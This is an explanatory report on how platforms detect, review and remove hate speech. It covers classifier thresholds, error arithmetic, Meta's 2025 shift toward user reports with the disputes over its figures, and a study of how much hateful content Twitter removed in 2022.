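# Human review in automated hate-speech moderation, and removal before or after a report

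## How platforms find, review and remove hate speech

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The large social media platforms forbid it in their rules, and many countries restrict it by law, though platforms and legislators draw the line in different places. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has called its rule "Hateful Conduct" since January 2025. Platforms enforce these rules through content moderation, which means checking posts against their policies and deciding what to do about them. Users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). People can't read all of it, so software has to pick out the small part that a person might look at.

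Removal of a hateful post is proactive when the platform's own systems find the post before any user complains, and reactive when the platform acts on a report from a user, an organisation or a public authority. In both cases, a person may or may not review the post before the platform removes it, and may or may not review it again if the author appeals. A platform can mistakenly remove a permitted post (a false positive), which silences its author, or leave up a post that breaks the rules (a false negative), which exposes people to the attack.

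This report follows the platforms' usage, in which a removal is proactive if the platform found the post before a user reported it. Some researchers and designers of moderation tools instead use "proactive" for measures aimed at authors before they post. Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, tested a dashboard that shows people the emotional tone of a comment before they post it. They class removal after posting as reactive, even when software does it.

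### One post, from publication to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman writes on Facebook that a stranger shouted at her on a bus. She quotes his words, including an ethnic slur, and adds that none of the other passengers spoke up.

Software checks a post as soon as a user publishes it. In the arrangement that Meta (2022) describes, a model predicts whether the post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The model is a classifier, which scores each post by how likely it is to break the rule. The enforcement system compares that score with one or more thresholds. In a simple version with two thresholds, the system deletes posts that score above the upper one without human review, queues those between the two for reviewers, and takes no action on those below the lower one. Facebook's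 *How We Review Content* (2020) describes much the same division, in which the systems remove a post automatically when they are "near-certain" and queue it for review when they are less certain.

Facebook (2021) said that it kept the upper threshold, for automatic removal, high because a lower one would affect people who describe their experiences of hate speech or condemn it. The woman on the bus is doing both, so a lower threshold could lead to her post being removed. Researchers have since run experiments on where to set the thresholds and which posts to send to a human reviewer.

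Suppose her post gets a middling score and enters the queue. Meta said in November 2024 that it ranks the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely the post is to break the rules. Posts reported by users and posts found by software are ranked together. Using scores to decide what reviewers see first is called triage, and it means that a report does not guarantee that a person will read the post. Meta adopted the system because its reviewers had spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about posts that were harmless or plainly within the rules. User reports still matter, however, because since January 2025 Meta has waited for one before acting on less serious violations, according to SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Beirut.

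The reviewer who opens the post probably works for an outside contractor rather than for Meta. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, describes this as typical of commercial moderation, with workers in lower-wage regions judging hundreds of items a day, in seconds each, from memorised rules that change frequently. The reviewer also marks which policy the post breaks, if any, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that these labels are used to train the software further. A hurried misreading can therefore affect decisions about other posts, because later versions of the classifier are trained on it.

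If the reviewer takes the quoted slur for an attack, the platform removes the post and notifies the author, who can appeal. According to the hateful-conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company allows appeals except where it sees extreme safety concerns, and it restores posts both after appeals and when it discovers a mistake on its own. A person does not necessarily review the appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says its staff will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it makes no such commitment for appeals over a single post. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users rights of appeal that do not depend on company policy. Appeals by authors correct only wrongful removals. If the stranger himself had posted the slur as an insult and the classifier had scored it too low, the post would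 have stayed up and he would have had no reason to complain.

### What starts the process, and who decides

Either software or a report can start the moderation process, and either software or a person can make the decision. Public discussion often treats these two choices as one. The EU separates them in its Transparency Database, to which large platforms must submit a record of every moderation action they take in the Union. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these records and could therefore examine automated detection and automated decision as separate fields.

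All four combinations occur. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, software both finds and removes the post in most of Meta's removals across all its rules. When software finds a post but its score is doubtful, the post goes to the review queue and a person decides, as in the case of the woman on the bus. The EU records contain a clear example of this from outside hate speech. Tessa and colleagues found that in a surge of actions against fraudulent advertising, which YouTube reported on 30 September 2024, detection was partly automatic and the decision wholly manual.

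In the older arrangement, a user reports a post and a person decides whether to remove it. In 2016, user reports led to the vast majority of Facebook's removals, and its reviewers spent most of their working day on reports. The remaining combination, in which a user reports a post and software decides, gets the least attention. Meta states that where its technology can analyse a reported post, it will automatically act on the post or decline to act. When someone reports an attack and is told that it breaks no rule, a classifier may have produced that answer.

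A platform that stops searching for hate speech and waits for reports may still use software to decide what to remove. It can also dismiss its human reviewers and keep searching as before.

### Why the words alone do not settle it

When a woman posts about a slur that a stranger shouted, she is mentioning the word rather than using it as he did. A classifier that has learned from examples which words tend to occur in hateful posts will find those words in both her post and his shout. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined tweets that classifiers had wrongly scored as hateful. Most were profane or aggressive but targeted no protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate, or had a meaning that depended on context or spelling. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) had already identified the underlying difficulty, which is that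 hateful posts share many linguistic features with the far more numerous permitted ones.

Satire is a harder case of the same problem. A satirist ridicules a bigot's opinion by stating it in the bigot's own terms, often without quotation marks, so a reader has to know the writer or the publication to get the joke. The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking. Members of a group may use the word among themselves with affection or defiance, though it would be an insult from an outsider, and a short post seldom shows whether its author belongs to the group.

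Coded terms convey a hateful meaning in innocent wording. Antisemites, for instance, have put three pairs of brackets around surnames to mark people as Jewish. Such codes change once outsiders learn them, so a classifier trained on last year's posts will tend to miss this year's codes. The usual error with coded terms is therefore to miss attacks, unlike with quotation, satire and reclaimed slurs, which mostly lead to wrongful removals.

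People have trouble with these cases too. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators, all trained native speakers, agreed only moderately on what counted as hate speech. A reviewer from the wrong region may not recognize a slur or understand a joke, so Facebook sent samples of posts to reviewers across different languages and regions, according to its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). Meta now claims that its newest systems understand regional code words, emoji and slang, but some of its employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

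### Finding copies

Some detection involves no judgment about meaning. Once a platform has decided that an image or video breaks its rules, it can compute a short string of digits from the file, called a hash, and add it to a list. It then checks the hash of each new upload against the list. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a tiny edit would be enough to evade detection. For images, platforms can instead use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures, and declare a match when two hashes differ in only a few places.

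A classifier estimates whether a new post breaks a rule, while hash matching checks only whether a post is a copy, or nearly a copy, of something already judged, and applies the earlier decision to it. Hash matching is therefore fast and reliable against a meme that thousands of people upload, but it cannot detect a new one. If a reviewer wrongly decides that a cartoon breaks the rules, every later copy is removed without anyone looking at it. Because hash matching compares the images and ignores the words around them, it can also remove a post that shares a racist meme in order to denounce it.

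A system that detects near-copies needs a threshold for similarity, which can be too loose or too strict. Meta illustrates this with three pictures. The first is a misleading image about public health. The second is a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar along the top, and should count as a copy. The third looks almost identical, but two small wording changes make its headline true. A loose threshold removes the accurate image along with the misleading one, and may remove millions of harmless posts on a large platform, while a strict threshold misses the screenshot.

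### Measuring the errors

Researchers describe a detector's performance with a few ratios that are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it flags. Researchers can compute precision and recall for removals in the same way. Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rule, before any detector is applied.

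Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence. Out of N posts, πN break the rule and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1−π)N posts are permitted, and it flags f(1−π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1−π))

Raising the threshold at which a classifier flags a post lowers the false-positive rate, which helps precision, but it also lowers recall, the share of hate speech that the classifier catches. Engineers cannot control how common hate speech is, and when it is very rare, most flagged posts can be false positives even if the false-positive rate is tiny.

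In an invented example, 3,000 of 1,000,000 posts are hateful. This prevalence of 0.3% is close to the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 2,400 of the hateful posts and 9,970 of the 997,000 permitted ones. The platform could remove everything flagged, or pass the flagged posts to reviewers who are right 90% of the time and spend 30 seconds on each. It could also switch the classifier off and have the same reviewers look only at the posts that users report, of which 600 are hateful and 1,200 are permitted.

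| Arrangement | Hateful posts removed | Permitted posts removed | Precision | Recall | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 2,400 | 9,970 | 19% | 80% | none |
| Classifier, then reviewers | 2,160 | 997 | 68% | 72% | about 103 hours |
| User reports, then reviewers | 540 | 120 | 82% | 18% | 15 hours |

A classifier that is wrong about one permitted post in a hundred removes four permitted posts for every hateful one it removes. Reviewers cut these wrongful removals by nine-tenths, but they also mistakenly clear 240 hateful posts. Waiting for user reports leads to by far the fewest wrongful removals, but it leaves 2,460 hateful posts up, compared with 840 when the classifier sends posts to reviewers.

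The reviewers are equally good in both arrangements, so the gap between 68% and 82% comes entirely from the mix of posts they receive. The flagged posts include 0.24 hateful posts for each permitted one (2,400 to 9,970). Reviewers remove nine-tenths of the hateful posts and one-tenth of the permitted ones, which multiplies that ratio by nine, to 2.2 among the removed posts. For reported posts, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 4.5. User reports act like a detector with poor recall and a very low false-positive rate.

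These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the classifier alone would reach a precision of 71%, higher than the classifier and reviewers together in the table. The reviewers' assumed accuracy of 90% is probably too high for flagged posts, because many of these are hard for people to judge too. At 80%, reviewers would remove 1,920 hateful and 1,994 permitted posts, and precision would fall to 49%. The favourable result for user reports depends on honest reporting. If an organised campaign raised the number of permitted posts in the reports from 1,200 to 5,400, reviewers with 90% accuracy would remove 540 of them, as many as the hateful posts they remove. The example also ignores how long posts stay up and how many people see them, which favours user reports because somebody has to see an attack before anyone can report it.

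Prevalence also affects how good a classifier appears in testing. *NaijaHate* (2024) compares Nigerian Twitter, where 0.16% of posts were hateful, with the usual English-language test sets, where the share is 31%. At those rates, the formula gives the invented classifier a precision of 97% on the test set and 11% on the platform, if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. A real classifier's would change, so this is only an illustration, but measured performance is also worse on representative data. Detectors reached an average precision (precision averaged over the range of possible thresholds) of 34% on representative Nigerian tweets. *HateDay* (2024) likewise found that standard tests greatly overstate how well detectors perform on randomly drawn posts, and that performance is especially low in non-European languages. The same difficulty affects any search for rare offences.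 *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) raises it for detecting the accounts of child sex offenders, which are rarer still.

### What the published figures measure

Platforms sometimes publish figures that have similar names but measure different things. Meta defines prevalence as a share of views, so a hateful post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. Its staff label the content in a sample of views by hand, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties, and report a range with 95% confidence. For hate speech on Facebook, the range was 0.10% to 0.11% of views in July to September 2020. Meta also describes prevalence as the views of violating content that it failed to prevent, so the figure measures what remains after enforcement and cannot be used as π in the formula.

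The proactive rate is the number of items that the platform found and acted on before a user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. Both classifier arrangements in the example score 100%, but so would a weak classifier that found only ten of 3,000 hateful posts, if nobody reported the rest. Meta's *Proactive rate* acknowledges that the measure does not reflect the violations the company missed, how long a post stayed up or how many people saw it before its removal. If a user reports a Facebook page and the reviewer finds a rule-breaking post on it, Meta also counts the removal of that post as proactive, unless someone had reported the post itself.

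The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns. It does not measure the error rate of all removals, because users choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have better cases or more patience than those who do not.

Meta has recently added a more direct figure, enforcement precision, which Social Media Today quotes it as defining as the percentage of correct removals out of all removals. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These averages cover all of Meta's rules, so precision on hate speech could be much lower without changing them much. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content users produced in a quarter. This is a much looser standard than precision, because the denominator includes all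 the content nobody would have thought of removing. In the invented example, the classifier and its reviewers wrongly remove 997 posts in a million, which is also just under 0.1%, but nearly a third of their removals are mistakes.

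## Facebook's move to automated detection and its partial return to user reports, 2017–2026

When Facebook began publishing enforcement reports in 2018, with figures going back to late 2017, its proactive rate for hate speech was 24%, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. This rate is the share of the hateful posts Facebook acted on that its systems found before users reported them. It was just above 70% in mid-2019, as Proto Thema's *Facebook ramps up efforts against hate speech* (2020) reported, and it reached 88.8% in the first quarter of 2020 and 94.5% in the second. Facebook reported a rate of about 97% for the last quarter of 2020.

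Software accounted for almost all of the growth in Facebook's action against hate speech between the first and second quarters of 2020. Facebook acted on 9.6 million items in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second. At the proactive rates it reported, its systems found about 8.5 million of these items before users reported them in the first quarter and 21.3 million in the second. The number that users reported first rose only from 1.1 million to 1.2 million. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, told reporters that the increase came largely from better automated detection, although the pandemic had disrupted human review. A person may still have decided many of the cases that software found first.

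### The hate speech that Facebook did not act on

The proactive rate counts only posts the platform acted on, so it can be very high while most hateful posts stay up. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform acts on 40, including 39 that its software found and one that a user reported. The proactive rate is 39/40, or 97.5%, but recall is only 4%. If the platform had rejected the user report, the proactive rate would have risen to 100%.

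Facebook's own employees reached a similar conclusion. In October 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, had copied before she left. In the documents, employees estimated that Facebook acted on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech, while its published proactive rate was above 95%. Both figures can be true, as the example shows.

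Rosen replied that prevalence was a better measure than removals because it measures how much hate speech people see. Facebook also demotes posts when it is not confident enough to delete them, and a count of removals leaves those posts out. He put prevalence at about 0.05% of views, roughly half the level three quarters earlier.

Prevalence is closer to what matters for most users, but it is a poor measure of how well detection works, because it would be low on any platform where few people post hate speech, even one with no detection. It is also an average over all users, and someone attacked for her religion will see far more than one hateful post in 2,000.

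### What happened after automatic deletions

Neither measure accounts for whether removing a post changes how people behave afterwards. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied this on Facebook, where Cheng's employer, Meta, scored every comment. They examined the classifier for violence and incitement, not the one for hate speech, so their results apply to hate speech only by analogy.

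Facebook hid a comment if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score passed a second, higher one. A true experiment would have meant deliberately leaving threats up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead compared what happened after comments that scored just above and just below the deletion threshold. These comments are probably very similar, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above the threshold, so the comparison works almost as if Facebook had chosen at random which comments to delete.

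The comparison needs one correction. Facebook deletes some comments below the threshold because users report them, and other systems spare some comments above it. The method, a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, allows for this by dividing one difference by another:

effect of a deletion = (difference in later behaviour across the threshold) / (difference in the share of comments deleted across the threshold)

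In an invented example, Facebook deletes 20% of the comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it. If users whose comments fall just above the threshold later break the rules 0.05 fewer times on average than users whose comments fall just below it, each deletion prevents 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 later violations.

The data covered 412 million comments that 1.3 million adults in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. For each thread and each user, the researchers took the first comment with a score within five percentage points of a threshold, gave more weight to comments closer to it, and counted what followed. They measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The averages in brackets are for cases just below the deletion threshold.

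| Group | Effect on later comments | Effect on later comments that Facebook hid or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments | 13.2 fewer (average 27.7) | 0.95 fewer (average 1.5) |
| The same kind of thread, leaving out the author of the deleted comment | 7.4 fewer | 0.88 fewer |
| First-time offenders, over 7 days | 4.6 fewer (average 13) | 0.12 fewer (average 0.23) |
| First-time offenders, over 28 days | no clear effect | 0.19 fewer |
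| Repeat offenders, over 28 days | no clear effect | 0.28 fewer |

In short threads, other people also broke the rules less after Facebook deleted a comment, which suggests the deletion kept the conversation from getting worse. First-time offenders soon went back to commenting about as much as before, but Facebook had to act on fewer of their comments. Deletions had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect in any group.

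The results hold only for American users and for comments near the thresholds that Facebook was using. The effect of deletion may be larger than estimated, because comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden rather than left untouched. The estimates could also be too high, because a user who learned to disguise threats from the classifier would look like one who had stopped making them. The study did not compare automatic deletion with deletion a day later after a user's report, so it does not show how much of the benefit a platform loses by waiting. It is more informative about small changes in the threshold, because those affect the kind of comment that the researchers compared.

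### The January 2025 change

Meta raised its thresholds in 2025 as part of a much larger change. On 7 January Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in a post titled "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes" that the company had been over-enforcing its rules and limiting legitimate political debate. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged the same day that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for wrongly removing fewer innocent people's posts, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*.

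Meta continues to search proactively for illegal content and for what it calls high-severity violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and drug dealing. For less severe violations, it relies more on user reports. Most hate speech falls into this second group, so a hateful post will usually stay up until a user reports it. Meta said it would also keep proactively hiding some other harmful material, such as bullying, from teenagers.

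Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and added signals to improve other classifiers. Meta also raised the thresholds for removal and in some cases required more than one layer of review before removing a post. It had already adjusted thresholds in 2023, when it lowered them for some content in the Middle East, but the later changes were far broader.

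Meta had reasonable grounds for some of these changes. It estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed the company's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and cited reports that these included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions uniformly, not only on contentious topics in American politics.

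At the same time, Meta loosened its hate-speech rule, removing restrictions on speech about immigration and gender. The revised rule permits users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, for example. This makes it difficult to compare Meta's figures from before and after January 2025. If Meta left up a post in February that it would have removed in December, the rule may now permit the post, nobody may have reported it, or it may have scored below the new threshold. Removals fall in all three cases, but Meta counts the post as hateful when it measures prevalence only in the last two. SMEX concluded that the stable figures for early 2025 probably do not reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms.

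If 20 of every 100,000 views were of hateful posts under the old rule, prevalence would be 0.02%. If views of the same kinds of posts rose to 30 in 100,000 after the change, but the new rule permitted a third of them, Meta would still report 0.02%, even though people were seeing 50% more of the posts the old rule prohibited.

### Fewer removals and a steady prevalence

The number of hateful posts that Meta acted on on Facebook fell from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. In the first quarter of 2025 it was 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Instagram had overtaken Facebook by this measure, with 8 million items in the third quarter of 2024, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts. Instagram's figure then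 fell from 7.4 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Facebook's 1.2 million is about the number of items it acted on after user reports alone in the second quarter of 2020.

The proactive rate fell too, although by less than the number of removals. Meta reported lower proactive rates across several policy areas in the first quarter of 2025, and Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* described a further significant decline for hateful conduct in the third. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, compared the six months before the change with the six months after it. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, CCDH found that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million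 to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If the user-report figures count posts that Meta acted on after a report, the proactive rate fell from 92% to 83% while automatic removals halved.

In early 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* estimated that Meta could halt 97% of its enforcement in key areas, including hate speech. The effect was smaller than the center had expected, so Meta evidently kept a good deal of its automated detection running.

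Meta reported that appeals and restored posts also declined in the first quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because users have fewer removals to appeal when a platform removes fewer posts.

Meta's main defence is that the prevalence of hateful conduct has not risen. Its reports since the change, through the first half of 2026, list the policy areas where prevalence moved, such as nudity, bullying and graphic violence, and have not included hateful conduct. In July 2026 Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion that hateful conduct made up roughly 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026).

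The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that removals could not have fallen by 79% with almost no effect on prevalence. The institute, an Australian charity, believes that either Meta had been removing enormous numbers of posts that nobody would have seen, or its prevalence measure fails to capture what users see. The institute also objects that a percentage makes the problem look small. It calculates that Facebook users in Australia see about 577,000 hateful posts a year for every 100,000 users, or nearly six each.

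The institute's estimate suggests the first explanation is quite possible. If the Australian rate held for Facebook's 3 billion users, they would see hate speech about 17 billion times a year, or 4.3 billion times a quarter. (The institute gives a worldwide total of 5.8 billion a year, which does not match its rate per user.) For prevalence to rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, users would have to see hate speech another 2.2 billion times in a quarter. Facebook acted on 4.6 million fewer items in the third quarter of 2025 than at the end of 2024, so those items would need to average about 470 views each. Many comments and posts from ordinary accounts probably reach far fewer people. Prevalence could therefore stay flat while millions more attacks remained up, many of them visible mainly to the people they targeted.

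Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. In the third quarter of 2025 it revised its reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled samples, and in March 2026 it announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. Good told the commission that Meta does not track hateful conduct by the group attacked, according to *Platforms can't measure antisemitism* in The Australian Jewish News. A rise in antisemitic posts could therefore go unnoticed in the total if attacks on other groups declined.

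When the commission asked Good about the 79% fall, he agreed that the number was roughly right but said he did not know whether the switch to user reports explained the whole fall. He called proactive removal "the gold standard" but said it carried a significant risk of over-enforcement, and that the old system had restricted Jewish users who were trying to speak out against antisemitism. Restricting those users is the same kind of error as removing a post that quotes a slur to condemn it.

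### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Meta reported in May 2025 that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised the claimed reduction to more than 75% on a weekly basis. Both claims concern the number of mistakes, which falls when a platform removes less content, even if its decisions are no more accurate. For example, if Meta halved both its removals and the share of them that were wrong, mistakes would fall by 75%.

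Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put global precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. This means about one removal in ten was a mistake, compared with Meta's estimate of one or two in ten for December 2024. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the error rate could have fallen by anything from almost nothing to half, but the earlier estimate left out large-scale spam attacks, so the two may not be fully comparable. By the first half of 2026, precision on Instagram had risen to around 92%.

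Meta estimates precision much as it estimates prevalence, by having staff label a sample, here drawn from the items it acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions on the two platforms. The staff apply Meta's own rules, so removing a post that the loosened rule now permits would count as a mistake in 2025 but as correct in 2024.

The combined figure for all policies is almost useless for judging how accurately Meta removes hate speech. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If about a tenth of Facebook's removals were wrong, it removed around 365 million items in total, and the 1.2 million items of hateful conduct were about 0.3% of these. Even if every hateful conduct removal had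 been a mistake, overall precision would have been only about 0.3 percentage points lower than if every one had been correct. Hateful conduct made up a larger share of removals on Instagram, about 1.6%, but this was still too small to affect overall precision much.

A platform that deleted only the most blatant slurs would have precision close to 100%, however much hate speech it missed. Meta's higher thresholds and reliance on reports will tend to lower its recall, but it publishes no estimate of recall.

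Meta disclosed in a summary that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 had more than doubled false positives during what it called a very brief period. In the summary, Meta did not say how long the period lasted, which policies the bug affected, or how many of the posts were restored.

### What outside researchers found

In its June 2026 report *Safety Off*, CCDH tried to measure the effect of the January changes directly. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of the 50 most-followed Republicans and 50 most-followed Democrats in the US House of Representatives, covering the six months before the changes and the six months after. They used language models to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. Because they applied the same rules to both periods, the loosening of the hate-speech rule does not distort their comparison, though it does distort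 Meta's own figures.

Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, and hate speech more than quadrupled, according to ASIS International (2026). The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content. As a share of all comments, abuse increased much less.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
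|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The share of comments that were hateful rose by about 70%, and the share that were threats by about two-thirds, while the share that were bullying did not change. These rates are a better guide than the raw counts to whether weaker enforcement let more hate through. The number of hateful comments rose fourfold, which matters to members of Congress who read them.

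Even this increase may have other causes. The first period included a presidential election campaign and the second included the opening months of Donald Trump's new term, and both could have affected what people wrote to politicians. CCDH had no comparison group from a platform that kept its rules. Its researchers checked the models' labels by hand and found them about 79% accurate, Ynetnews reported. This figure probably refers to the comments the models flagged, since a 21% error rate across all 8 million comments would have produced well over a million false flags. If so, about a fifth of the flagged comments were not violations. The ratio between the two periods would still be about right if the models made mistakes equally often in both.

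A Meta spokesperson responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, and that the company could not address the claims without seeing the full research. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that Meta did not comment on a list of the abusive comments that *WIRED* had sent it, but that many of them disappeared from Facebook hours before CCDH published its report. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because comments on the pages of 100 politicians make up a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Hate speech there could rise sharply without affecting the global average.

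Three campaigning groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, surveyed more than 5,000 people about their experience on Meta's platforms after the change and concluded that harmful content had increased (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025, *More Hate, Fewer Protections*). Such a survey can reasonably show whether people feel less safe, but it cannot establish how much more hate speech they saw. The groups' petitions against Meta's policy had collected over 136,000 signatures by the time UltraViolet published *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, and people who already opposed the change may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

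Under the new arrangement, enforcement depends heavily on how Meta responds to user reports. Good told the commission that reactive enforcement remained very effective because users were still reporting harmful content and Meta was still removing it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram's response by using the ordinary reporting tool to report 150 accounts and 103 posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or about 7% of the total, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Meta replied that its commitment to tackling antisemitism was unchanged.

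The ADL chose the items by its own standards, so Meta's rules may have permitted some of them, and 253 reports are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole platform. In 20 cases, though, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. According to Information Age, the royal commission heard that Meta at first found no violation in at least four antisemitic Facebook posts that appeared during the commission's hearings, and removed them only after a request for a second review.

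## One day of hate speech on Twitter: what was removed and what reviewers could have stopped

Outside researchers find it hard to measure how much hate speech a platform removes because they need a representative sample of all posts, including those nobody reported. Academics could collect data on that scale from Twitter (now X) until Elon Musk bought it in late October 2022. Tonneau and colleagues used one day of tweets from September 2022 to measure how much hate speech disappeared from the platform, then simulated how much of it human reviewers could have kept people from seeing.

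### The tweets and their labels

The researchers began with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 21 September 2022, which another team had downloaded about ten minutes after each was posted. For each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and another 15,000 in a draw that favoured tweets with more likes, replies and shares. Samples of the same size for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya brought the total to 540,000.

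Three trained annotators, all native speakers, read the text of each tweet and labelled it hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy. An offensive tweet was abusive or profane but attacked no protected group, so the hate-speech policy did not cover it. Each tweet usually received the majority label, but the lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and could correct its label.

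Agreement among the annotators was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. For 423 of the hateful tweets, the researchers also counted how many of the three annotators had independently recognised the hate. All three had done so for 103 tweets, two for 151, and only one for 169. Those 169 tweets, 40% of the total, were labelled hateful only after discussion or the lead author's review.

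### What had disappeared after five months

In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. The share was highest in French (0.60%) and lowest in Portuguese (0.11%). This scales up to about 225,000 hateful tweets in these languages over the whole day, about 11,000 of which threatened or called for violence.

When the researchers looked for the 706 tweets again in February 2023, 144 of them (20.4%) were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. The other 11.8% had disappeared individually, and Twitter's data do not show whether the company or the user deleted them. Twitter had therefore removed at most 20.4% of the tweets by then, and may have removed far fewer.

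Ordinary tweets disappear too, because people delete their old tweets and Twitter suspends spammers. Tonneau and colleagues therefore estimated how much more likely a hateful tweet was to disappear than a similar tweet without hate. The difference was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6), and it fell to almost zero once they also accounted for scams and adult content. Scam tweets were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and tweets with adult content were 17 points more likely. By these estimates, Twitter removed perhaps three in every 100 hateful tweets because they were hateful, and possibly none.

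The suspension figures are slightly more favourable to Twitter. It suspended nearly the same share of users who had posted a hateful tweet (8.4%) as of other users (8.2%). But among users whose accounts and other tweets were similar, those with a hateful tweet had about 1.7 times the odds of suspension of those with a neutral one. For scams and adult content, the odds were 4.6 times as high.

Twitter does not seem to have focused on the worst cases. Violent hateful tweets disappeared about as often as other hateful tweets (20.0% against 20.4%), but with only 60 violent tweets, the study could have detected only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more. Across the eight languages, hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, though the country samples did not clearly show the same pattern. Only 16% of hateful tweets in German had disappeared, even though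 Germany's NetzDG law threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million.

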